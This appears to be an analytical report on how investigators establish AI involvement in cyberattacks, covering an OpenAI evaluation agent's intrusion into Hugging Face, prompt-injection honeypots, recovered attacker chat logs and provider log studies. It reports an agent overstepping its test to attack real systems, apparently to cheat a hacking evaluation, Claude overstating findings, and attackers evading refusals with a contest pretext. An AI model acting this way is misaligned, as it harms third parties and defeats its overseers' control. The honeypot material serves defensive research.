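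The daily totals show that tempo adds little evidence of AI involvement. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. No individual could keep that up for 24 hours, but a small team working in shifts might, and a script could do it easily. The attacker's choice of techniques also revealed little. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as new, "not the moves it makes".

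OpenAI, meanwhile, did not at first recognise the attack as its own. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together OpenAI's side from its talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 16 July, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. By 19 July it had found that agents in its own cyber evaluations had attacked its internal systems, and it began to revoke the credentials involved, some of which belonged to Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke those, it learned that Hugging Face already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the likely source.

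Stolen credentials, an ordinary kind of evidence, connected the attack to OpenAI's models. Until then, the public had only Hugging Face's account. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that same day, called the breach one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack.

It remained somewhat unclear which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all with their refusals of hacking requests reduced for testing. A week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public. By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident primarily to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who had filled in the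 "which model" entry in July might have attributed too much of the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, and would then have compared the harm with the wrong benchmark score.

Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly between 7 and 13 July, studying how the agents behaved. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of their work, so they did not audit how the company traced the attack to itself.

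OpenAI's information also helped explain the agent's motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to cheat on a test of its hacking ability, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This would have been hard to guess without knowing that there was a test. Accidents at AI companies may be useful for validation partly because someone can eventually supply such details. If a criminal had run the same attack with an open-weight model on private machines, Hugging Face might still know little more about the model than it did on 16 July.

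### Honeypots

Defenders can create an unusual error instead of waiting for one to turn up in a real intrusion. A honeypot is a decoy system built to be attacked, so its owner can decide what visitors will encounter. Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, used one to look for AI agents among the bots that constantly probe the internet.

They modified a standard honeypot that imitates a server with SSH, a common method of logging in to a remote computer. They hid messages to language models in the login banner, the output of common commands and some of the files, a technique called prompt injection. In one message, they told the model to run a meaningless command, "cat8193", before doing anything else. In another, they said the command needed a key, the name of the first US president. If the visitor complied, the honeypot then prompted the visitor for its original instructions.

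An ordinary script should fail the reply test because it can't understand the message. A person could pass, so Reworr and Volkov also checked whether the answers came within about 1.7 seconds. They concluded that one visitor was probably a person who played along, because it followed the instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Another visitor complied with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although it never revealed its own instructions.

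The latest counts on Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, run to December 2025. Out of 16,629,593 interactions, 14 passed the reply test and counted as "potential" AI agents. Three of those also passed the timing test and counted as "confirmed". The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

If one in a million ordinary interactions passed the reply test by accident, there would be about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 detections. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* acknowledges that people pretending to be a model can pass the reply test. The timing test should remove most of them, but someone curious about the trap could write a script that returned the expected answers instantly. "Confirmed" means that a visitor passed both tests, and nobody has independently established that a model was behind the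 visit.

Dividing 14 by 16.6 million also doesn't give the share of attackers who use AI, because one attacker can account for thousands of interactions. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which used decoy AI servers to study attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by them, reports 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, or roughly 100 per address. Palisade's honeypot imitates a weakly protected SSH server, and Reworr and Volkov point out that attackers who go after better-defended targets may never visit it.

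Some agents will avoid decoys if their operators warn them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent called Rouxii that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time without the list.

Newer models also recognise prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues used a well-known injection to ask five models to identify themselves. None gave its real name in 30 runs. The agents often replied, which would still reveal that they were models, but every one recognised the message as an injection. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers assessed for suspicion, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or trap.

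*Say Shibboleth*, a successor system that Reworr helped build, therefore avoids addressing the model directly. Its decoys offer something worth stealing, such as access keys, but the visitor must first fill in realistic forms. One field is for the model's name, presented as a requirement for the connection. Others require short texts, such as a risk assessment. The system uses the first model name given that is not a common fake. If there is none, it compares the writing with samples from known models.

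The system identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two of the decoys, mostly because agents named themselves. Using only the agents' writing, it was right just 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on the other in the basic test. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents obeyed in 92% of runs, and accuracy fell to 8%. Accuracy rose back to 79% when the system ignored the names of models for which it had no writing samples. However, all the false names in that experiment belonged to such models, so the fix would not stop an attacker who used the name of a model for which the system did have samples.

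The bigger problem for AI attribution is that agents produced every run in the evaluation. Pasquini and colleagues did not report how often a script or a person would set off the traps, so their 90% is the accuracy of naming the model when one is already known to be involved. The writing-style comparison always returns the closest match among the known models, so if a human intruder wrote the risk assessment and left out the model's name, the system would still attribute the text to a model.

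The researchers have begun a small deployment on the internet, which has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the system identified the attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness was among those tested, so the identification presumably relied on what the attacker reported about itself. It may well be right, but a honeypot records nothing on the attacker's machine that could confirm it.

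## Chat logs and files recovered from attackers' own servers

An attacker's own server can supply evidence that a decoy can't. Attackers often rent servers to run their tools and store what they steal, and some leave one open to the internet without a password. Anyone who finds it can read the attacker's instructions to the model, the commands the model ran and sometimes the stolen data.

The security company CloudSEK (2026) found a server like this in use by an affiliate of the Aurora ransomware gang, someone who attacks victims with the gang's malware for a share of the ransom. A web page that required no login listed the affiliate's entire home directory, which held stolen credentials filed by victim, a history of typed commands, chat logs from the coding assistant Cursor, and the ransomware itself. Investigators can use files like these to establish that the attacker used AI, and often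 which model, at which stages and for what work. The files provide much less information about harm, or about what the attacker would have managed without AI.

### Matching a transcript to an intrusion

A coding agent's transcript typically contains the user's prompts, the commands the model ran and their output. To tie it to an intrusion, an investigator looks in the victim's logs for the same commands, on the machine named in the transcript, at the same time. Suppose the model copies "q3_clients.zip" from a server at 02:14 in the transcript, and the victim's log for that server records the same file leaving at 02:14. That is a strong match because the file name is distinctive. A request for the current user's name would be a weak match, since nearly every intruder makes one. But forty ordinary commands in the same order, with the same time gaps between them, are unlikely to match by chance,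 even if the two clocks are an hour apart.

A victim's log may not contain the attacker's real address. The operator in CloudSEK's report sent everything through rented relays, so victims would have seen only the relays' addresses. The recovered files help with this too, because they revealed some of those addresses.

Many victims keep poor logs or won't share them, and investigators then have to rely on other details that would be difficult to fake. CloudSEK matched four victims in the operator's records to entries on the website where Aurora names the companies it has robbed, and the organisational and technical details agreed. Such a match confirms that the intrusion happened, but not which steps the model carried out.

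Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, started from the victim's side instead. In April 2026 an intruder at a Mexican transport organisation repeatedly failed to copy a password database, then worked through a series of numbered scripts with successive fixes. Unit 42 linked the address the intruder used for stolen data to other servers, one of which hosted NextChat, a web interface for language models. It inferred that a model had written the corrected scripts. The inference is reasonable, but people also number their scripts, and the report doesn't match any prompt to a script.

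An investigator who has the prompts can see which decisions the attacker made and which the AI made. Trend Micro published a table of a Russian-speaking attacker's prompts beside the actions that followed, and it shows that the attacker chose the targets while the AI did the technical work. When the attacker asked which infected machines were online, the AI looked them up. When the attacker asked what files were on a particular doctor's computer, the AI sent that machine the command to list them.

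The log of a single session can make it look as if the model initiated an action that followed from the attacker's earlier instructions. In one session during the Mexican government breaches, Claude Code acted on a civil registry server in ways the attacker hadn't requested in that session. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) points out that these actions fitted standing instructions the attacker had saved earlier.

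Recovered files can also show that a model had little to do with the break-ins. Check Point Research describes Bissa Scanner, a mass-exploitation platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanner's code and to pick out the most valuable victims, but, as with Zerofot, the scanner carried out the attacks without a model.

### The Mexican government breaches

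Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government organisations, including the federal tax authority and Mexico City's civil registry. Gambit Security, a young Tel Aviv company, discovered the campaign because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*.

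Gambit's technical report, as quoted in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, lists 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 AI-executed commands across 34 sessions. The average of about five commands per prompt suggests that the attacker was probably directing the AI fairly closely, although some prompts could still have led to long stretches of unattended work. Gambit also recovered over 400 attack scripts.

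SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarizes Gambit's findings, explains that the attacker gave two models different jobs. Claude Code helped with the break-ins by revising exploit code and running commands on live systems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and wrote 2,597 reports about them. The attacker then used the reports to set new tasks for Claude.

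Gambit estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The obvious way to compute such a share is:

*Claude's share = remote commands that Claude generated and ran ÷ all remote commands in the recovered record*

SOCRadar, Hackread and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* repeat the 75% figure without giving the total. If the 5,317 commands are the 75%, the total would be about 7,100, with roughly 1,800 run by the attacker or ordinary scripts. However, Expert Insights describes the 75% as activity "generated through AI-assisted workflows", which might also include commands that the attacker ran with a script Claude had written. The figure would then combine two different levels of AI involvement.

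A share of commands is an odd measure of contribution, whatever the exact method, because a command that lists a folder counts as much as one that opens a database of taxpayers. GPT-4.1's reports wouldn't count, even if the attacker used them to decide where to go next. If a script sends the same request to 300 servers, the analyst has to decide whether to count that as one command or 300.

The evidence that the attacker used Claude is very good. In a separate analysis of files from one of the attacker's servers, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), Oasis Security found Spanish-language Claude logs beginning on 27 December 2025, scripts the model had written, and signs of about 150GB of stolen data. A third company, Unit 42, traced the transport intrusion from a victim's network to a server at the same internet address. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it had investigated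 the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

Even so, the public accounts only partly fill the "which model" entry. SOCRadar and Hackread identify the OpenAI model as GPT-4.1 but refer to the other only as Claude Code, which is the agent software, not the model running in it. Claude Code could also have run more than one model during the seven-week campaign.

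The harm is less certain. SOCRadar lists 195 million taxpayer records as stolen, whereas Hackread says the attacker accessed them, which may not mean copying them all. SOCRadar says the attacker took 13,800 voter-card records from the electoral institute and could probably have reached tens of millions. Live Science quotes Gambit's report as listing "295 civil records", while SOCRadar gives around 220 million for Mexico City alone. A missing word such as "million" may explain the difference, but a dataset that used the smaller figure would be wrong by a factor of about a million.

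The tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, mentions official denials but still classes the case as an AI incident that caused harm. Government agencies have reason to play down a breach, and Gambit had reason to publicise one because it had announced $61 million in funding the week before. Command logs and citizens' records on the same server make a complete denial hard to believe, but they don't show how much data the attacker took from each agency.

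It is also hard to say how much of the harm was uplift. SOCRadar reports that the attacker asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems, which suggests that the model supplied knowledge the attacker lacked. The clearest example is the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, which Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help analyse. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered artefacts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker seemed to know little or nothing about industrial control systems and that Claude did the difficult reconnaissance. The attempt to get into those systems failed.

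Dragos concluded that Claude sped up the intrusions into ordinary office networks by quickly applying known techniques. SOCRadar reports that about 40 minutes passed between Claude's first refusal and code running on a live government server. But no record shows how long the same attacker would have taken without Claude. Several of the agencies had old, unpatched software, so a patient attacker might have got in anyway.

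Estimates of AI uplift also depend on the number of attackers. SOCRadar credits a single operator with the output of a team, while Live Science describes a small group. If several people shared the accounts, some of the apparent uplift came from the additional people, not the AI.

### Aur0ra

Gambit found another exposed server, this one belonging to Aur0ra, a new Russian-speaking ransomware gang. It held 28 chat sessions with Cursor's AI agent. According to OODA Loop, the logs in this case did include a model version, "claude-4.5-sonnet-thinking".

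Reuters read parts of the chat data while they were still online. In an article carried by Business Standard, it identified six victims that Gambit had not named, including the Belgian cleaning-products maker Christeyns and the German garage-door manufacturer Teckentrup. The agent reported connecting to one company's private network and recommended a well-known attack tool for use against another. The gang almost certainly used AI during live intrusions.

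However, Reuters could not establish how much the agent had helped with the break-ins, or whether every breach led to stolen data and an extortion attempt. None of the six companies responded to its questions.

The attackers' chats may not show how much the agent contributed, because they cover only what the attackers did through it. If the gang already had a stolen password, for example, the agent's successful login is less impressive than it looks. The attackers may also have done some of the work in another window, and the agent's reports of progress may be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* notes that the agent did not always achieve its objectives.

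Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster". He had studied the sessions, which gives his opinion some weight, but it is still a judgement, with no measured time for the same work without the agent. "50 percent faster" could also mean either that a ten-hour job now takes five hours, or that the gang works at one and a half times its old speed and needs six hours and forty minutes. Either way, the time saved only adds to the harm if the gang uses it to attack more victims or to finish before somebody notices.

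Reported victim counts differ. Reuters reported at least seven companies, Infosecurity Magazine reported ten, and CloudSEK reported more than twenty compromised organisations, with extensive access at seventeen. CloudSEK and Gambit published their reports on the same day, but it isn't clear that they were studying the same person. Gambit's sessions ended in May, whereas CloudSEK reports active use of Cursor in the final weeks of a record that ran until July. They may have found two affiliates of one gang, or different parts of one affiliate's work. A researcher who guessed wrong would count some intrusions twice or merge separate ones.

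CloudSEK's record could be unusually useful for estimating uplift if the operator started using Cursor late. The operator explored every network the same way and relied mostly on public exploit code, so the earlier attacks could serve as a baseline for the AI-assisted ones. Researchers could compare how long the operator took to get from first access to control of a network before and after adopting Cursor. CloudSEK doesn't report this comparison, and it would be rough, because the operator was also gaining experience and the later victims may have been easier or harder to attack. It would still be better than an analyst's impression of how much time the tool saved.

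Leak sites are a poor record of the harm ransomware gangs do. Reuters notes that the victims a gang names are usually those that didn't pay a ransom. Only about one in five of the victims CloudSEK confirmed had appeared on Aurora's site. CloudSEK used a key from the ransomware to read one victim's negotiation, which ended in payment, and traced the money with the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. The wallet held 7 bitcoin, which CloudSEK thought more likely came from several victims than from one. CloudSEK won't name the victim that paid, so outsiders can't connect the payment to a particular intrusion or to what Cursor did there.

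### The Gentlemen operator, South Korean banks and Cairn

The suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code inside six organisations. Gambit linked the operator to The Gentlemen, a ransomware service, with medium confidence. Help Net Security reports that at an Australian energy utility, Claude tried to change the firewall settings, ran into errors, and uploaded an edited configuration, after which nobody could reach the firewall. The operator probably didn't intend this outage, but it still counts as uplift if it would not have happened without the model. A benchmark would probably score the same action as a failed step.

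Claude was more successful at another victim. When the operator asked which databases mattered most, Claude picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. The operator already had access to both, and Claude helped by judging what was worth stealing, a skill that few hacking exercises test.

Several models may take part in one campaign. The security company CrowdStrike described attacks on at least nine South Korean banks between late September and early October 2026, according to a Mediafax report citing Reuters. It found sessions in which the attacker used Claude Code, along with signs of DeepSeek, GLM and Grok, and ARTEX, an open-source tool for AI-assisted security testing. A researcher who didn't know which model did what would have no single benchmark score to compare with the outcome.

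The attacker in the Korean case also used AI to look for places to sell stolen data and to write a fake CV for a cybersecurity researcher. Neither task shows that a model can break into a bank. According to some accounts, the breaches affected about 25,000 people, but investigators had not established the final extent of the damage or whether the same operation was behind every breach. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

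Snorre Fagerland, a senior threat researcher, searched the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform that sets AI agents to work on a problem. Users had left these copies exposed by accident. Mehr News Agency, citing Reuters, reports that he found about 12 malicious uses from 2 October onwards and could watch the criminals without alerting them. One Chinese-speaking attacker left almost everything to the agents, which spent hours probing websites and breaking into them. AI was much more involved in this case than in the Aur0ra chats, where the attacker kept giving short orders.

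Fagerland's report did not discuss that attacker's victims. Reuters identified them from the activity on the platform, as it had done from the Aur0ra chats. A dataset would need the victims' identities before anyone could use it to investigate the harm, and in both cases journalists had to supply them.

### Which attackers get found

Investigators mostly learned of these cases because the attackers made mistakes. Check Point Research says that every operation in its March–April digest was discovered through attackers' security failures or monitoring by AI companies, not the victims' defences. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* also mentions attackers' security mistakes in connection with Gambit's three cases from August. Attackers who used the same models in the same way but password-protected their servers would probably be missing from the record.

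Careless attackers may get more or less uplift from AI than others do, so recovered cases could bias estimates in either direction. Unit 42 expects less experienced attackers to adopt AI and to keep exposing their own servers. If that is right, recovered cases overrepresent people who needed a model's help, and the average uplift in them will be higher than among attackers in general. But a skilled and careful crew might do far more damage with the same model. Correcting for the bias is a separate statistical problem.

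How attackers use AI also affects what they leave behind. An agent running on an attack server can leave transcripts, instructions and scripts there, but an attacker who types questions into a chatbot on their own laptop leaves no trace of them on the server. Evidence from exposed servers will therefore tend to show the use of agents and miss the use of chatbots for advice. It will probably also over-represent long campaigns with many victims, since a server that stays online for months is easier to find than one that disappears after a weekend.

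The cases found also depend on what investigators look for. Fagerland found Cairn users by searching for Cairn. The Mexican, Aur0ra and Gentlemen cases all came from one company, Gambit, so a change in its search methods could look like a change in how criminals use AI. A dozen malicious uses of Cairn also can't be converted into a share of all attacks without knowing how many attackers kept their copies private or never used the platform.

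Recovered servers provide much stronger evidence that an attacker used AI than that an attacker didn't. This is a problem for testing benchmarks, which requires comparing attacks made with and without a model. If CloudSEK had found no Cursor logs in the attacker's home directory, the attacker could still have been asking a chatbot for advice on another computer.

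## What AI companies can see in their own logs

The company running that chatbot would have a record of the attacker's questions. Providers of hosted models, which customers use over the internet rather than download, can log each user's questions and the model's replies. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates these logs as the clearest and most detailed source on AI use in attacks. They can also cover attackers who never leave a server exposed. But they mainly show the model's side of an attack, and outsiders see only what the provider chooses to publish.

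### From a flagged request to a published case

A case often starts with a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of misuse. A request for code that encrypts every file on a company's network should score highly. Many other requests are ambiguous because penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, need the same help as criminals. Attackers take advantage of this. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a China-linked actor who got advice on exploiting software by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag competition, and who began later requests with the same claim because it had worked.

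Analysts then review the flagged accounts and look for others that belong to the same person. Two accounts might share a payment card or internet address, or be used to work on the same unfinished program. If the analysts decide that the user is an attacker, the company bans the accounts. It may also warn victims, sometimes late, and pass technical details to other companies or a government. The public may eventually get a summary of a few paragraphs. iTnews reports that Google did not disclose how it monitors Gemini, which makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how many attackers it misses.

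A full log would be enough to fill in the "which model" entry in an incident record, because the provider knows which version answered each request. If the model was running as an agent, the log can also include its tool calls, which instruct other software to run a command or open a file. The results normally go back to the model, so the provider may also see information such as a list of the files on a victim's computer.

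Attackers sometimes unintentionally reveal details of their operations to AI companies. A group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST asked Gemini for help with a script that contained its encryption keys and the addresses of its command-and-control servers. According to iTnews, these details allowed a wider disruption of the group's campaign. An incident responder at one victim might have found an address, but probably not the keys.

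An AI company usually doesn't learn how an attack ended. If a model writes a data-stealing program and the user copies it to another computer, the company's log may contain the whole program but no record of whose data was stolen. Similarly, Google saw groups use Gemini to draft propaganda articles and other material, but had not found any of it in circulation.

Even when a tool call appears to succeed, the provider may not be able to tell whether it reached a real company's server or a practice server, because both can return the same text. The provider also won't see work that the attacker did by hand or with another company's model. The log may therefore contain nearly everything the model did but almost no information about any resulting harm.

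### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat intelligence team had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue.

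There were about 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so an observation, which is not the same as an attack, is probably one technique appearing in one account's summary. If so, someone who wrote fifty malicious programs with Claude would add no more to the malware development count than someone who wrote one.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. ATT&CK's category for developing capabilities covered 574 accounts, or 69%, and 560 accounts had worked on malware. About 65% had help disguising files or code, and 55% had help weakening a target's defences. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to get from one machine to others inside a victim's network, known as lateral movement. Attacks on cloud systems were also less common than the researchers would expect from their prominence in real-world intrusions.

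The software an attacker chose is a poor guide to how they used AI. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself. But far fewer used Claude to move around a victim's network, and many evidently used an agent mainly to write programs.

The percentages describe only the accounts that Anthropic banned and that had enough detail for the researchers to map to ATT&CK. The sample probably excludes people who asked only a couple of questions about an error message, and attackers whose requests looked like ordinary programming. It therefore probably overstates how many techniques a typical attacker who uses AI needs help with.

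Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, contains a related analysis of 793 actors. Anthropic supplied the data, so the analysis isn't independent confirmation. Guru and colleagues explain that Verizon received 11 months of data and that they added a twelfth for their own study. If nothing else changed, the extra month contributed 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 a month over the first 11. The drop could mean that there were fewer attackers or that analysts had finished writing up fewer cases.

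The study also reports results for Claude as a whole, although Anthropic released several versions during the year. Anthropic could presumably separate the accounts by version. Until it does, outsiders cannot use the study to see whether attackers did more with the versions that score higher on benchmarks.

### A risk score that doesn't predict success

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 using a system they call ARiES, the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

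*risk score = actor's threat profile + model's contribution to the requested harm + observed or potential impact*

Guru and colleagues add the parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them because a provider often lacks evidence on one part. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working exploit with a coding agent, and the exploit could spread between machines. Multiplication would give a score of zero because the user has no malicious intent, but with addition, the account would still come to an analyst's attention. The same is true of an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim.

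This is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but it makes the score a poor measure of harm. An attacker who did serious damage with little help from Claude could get the same score as someone who received a lot of help and never attacked anybody. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls this "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

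Better detection could in principle account for the whole increase. Suppose 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic documents 200 of the low-risk attackers and 100 of the higher-risk ones, so 33% of its sample is higher-risk. In the second half, it again documents 200 low-risk attackers, but it has become better at finding higher-risk ones and documents 250. The higher-risk share of its sample would rise to 56% even though the mix of attackers stayed the same.

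Guru and colleagues also report a change in what attackers asked for. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This fits their view that attackers are increasingly using AI inside networks. But the figures come from the same banned accounts, so better detection of live intrusions by the company would produce much the same shift.

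The scoring system further complicates the comparison because it gives some of the highest weights to lateral movement, password theft and web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server), so more requests for these techniques automatically raise scores. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as having unusual "predictive power", but it predicts Anthropic's own score, which nobody has compared with what victims lost.

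To check whether the ranking depended too much on one component, the researchers removed technical sophistication from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to leaving out that component, but it could still have little to do with harm.

Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to detect techniques associated with high scores. This should help it stop dangerous users, but its next sample will probably contain more high-scoring accounts even if attackers behave as before. Running the same classifiers over the logs from both periods would give a fairer comparison, if the company still has those logs.

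### The dispute over GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic announced an operation called GTG-1002, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, such as file hashes and server addresses, which let others recognise the same attack. Security companies routinely include these in their reports. Without them, a company that suspected it was a victim could not search its own logs for a match, and an outside investigator could not connect Anthropic's account to a known intrusion.

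Others doubted how autonomous or novel the operation was. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why attackers should get so much out of models that regularly frustrate everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which made its model look powerful and its staff vigilant. But the company also volunteered that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

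Beaumont's objection is compatible with Anthropic's account. Guru and colleagues explain that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to existing open-source attack tools. They counted 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. They claim the case is novel because Claude chose and carried out a long series of steps itself.

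The percentage is harder to defend because, like Gambit's 75% for the Mexican breaches, it depends on what the analyst counts. Anthropic's logs also cover only the work that involved Claude. If the group did other work by hand or with another model, the true share would be lower.

Publishing indicators would not have settled this part of the dispute, because a server address in a victim's log could confirm the intrusion and its date but not whether Claude or a person chose the next command. An outside reviewer would need the transcripts and, ideally, the victims' logs to compare them with. Investigators had such logs for some of the transcripts recovered from attackers' servers.

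Anthropic's later study partly addresses this. Guru and colleagues give GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 and state that it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They describe the set-up in more detail but don't name the victims or explain how Anthropic calculated the 80 to 90%. They also say that Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. Some of those partners may have been able to check the case privately, but no such check has been published for other researchers to cite.

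The Mexican breaches and the Hugging Face intrusion, for which outsiders had much better evidence, make it harder to doubt that a model could do this sort of work. Neither case confirms the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002. A dataset could reasonably record that the attackers used Claude and that Claude ran much of the operation, with the figure marked as the provider's estimate, but it could record little about harm.

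### Google's reports and the French websites

Google can sometimes see both sides of an attack because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates intrusions for victims. Google's May 2026 report drew on Mandiant's cases, Gemini and its own research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* lists similar sources for the November 2026 edition: Mandiant's incident responses, global tracking of attackers, and defences on Google's platforms.

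However, a particular finding may rest on only one of these sources. In May, Google reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. The prompts are strong evidence of what the group asked for, but they don't show whether any of the exploits worked against a victim. Google's logs also couldn't confirm that AI had helped develop the criminals' zero-day exploit, because the company didn't think the criminals had used Gemini.

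The main case in Google's report of 16 November came from another kind of evidence, an attacker's exposed server. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* reports that the server held exploit_agent, a system that compared the code of web software before and after a security update. It looked for changes that might reveal the flaw the update had fixed, then formed a theory about how to exploit the flaw and tested it. The operator didn't have to approve each step. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, obtaining more passwords, installing web shells and removing those of rival attackers.

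Traces of victims on the server suggested that the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her team had identified of an attacker automating everything from finding the flaw to using it for unauthorised access. But Cybersecurity360 notes that the report has no verified list of victims or count of successful intrusions, and Information Age reports that many AI-generated exploits failed. There is therefore good evidence that somebody built an automated attack system, but only weak evidence of how much it harmed French websites.

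Press coverage has sometimes missed this distinction. *Un seuil important a été dépassé* (Leclerc, 2026) says that an AI hacked French sites on its own, and contrasts the case with a February 2026 statement by France's cyber agency that it knew of no AI-aided attacks on French targets. The two accounts could both be true even if the attacks had begun before the statement, since a victim could report a break-in without knowing that an AI agent was behind it.

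Secondary accounts of another case in the report also differ in confidence. In August 2026, attackers exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Information Age states that language models helped test the flaws and compile lists of targets in a campaign against hundreds of organisations. Cybersecurity360 says only that the attackers may have used AI to speed up the work, and describes this as the analysts' judgement. A dataset would therefore record AI involvement as either established or possible, depending on which article it used.

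OpenAI's threat reports are closer to Anthropic's in the evidence they use. OpenAI's October 2025 report covers groups of banned ChatGPT accounts and generally describes attackers adding AI to methods they already used. Such reports are good evidence of what users asked ChatGPT to do, but OpenAI has no counterpart to Mandiant that regularly sees what happened to the victims. This limitation mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to recognise an attack by its own agents.

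### What providers miss

The most obvious gap in AI companies' logs is the use of open-weight models. An attacker who downloads one and runs it on private machines sends the developer no requests to log. The attacker can also use such a model for part of the work and hosted models for the rest. According to Cybersecurity360, exploit_agent combined models on outside services with models that ran locally.

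Attackers can also split the work between providers. In the Mexican breaches, Anthropic's logs would have covered the break-ins, while OpenAI's would have covered the analysis of data from the tax authority's servers. On their own, some of the requests to OpenAI may have looked like an administrator's questions about a large network. Neither company could have determined from its own logs what the other's model contributed.

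When someone uses stolen access to an AI service, which security companies call LLMjacking, the provider logs the activity under the victim's account. Cybersecurity360 reports that the fraudulent charges in some incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million before the victim stopped them. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to get into a company's cloud account, turned on AI services there and tried to get more graphics hardware to run AI workloads. The provider might see a legitimate business suddenly using a lot of AI, with no indication of who was using the account.

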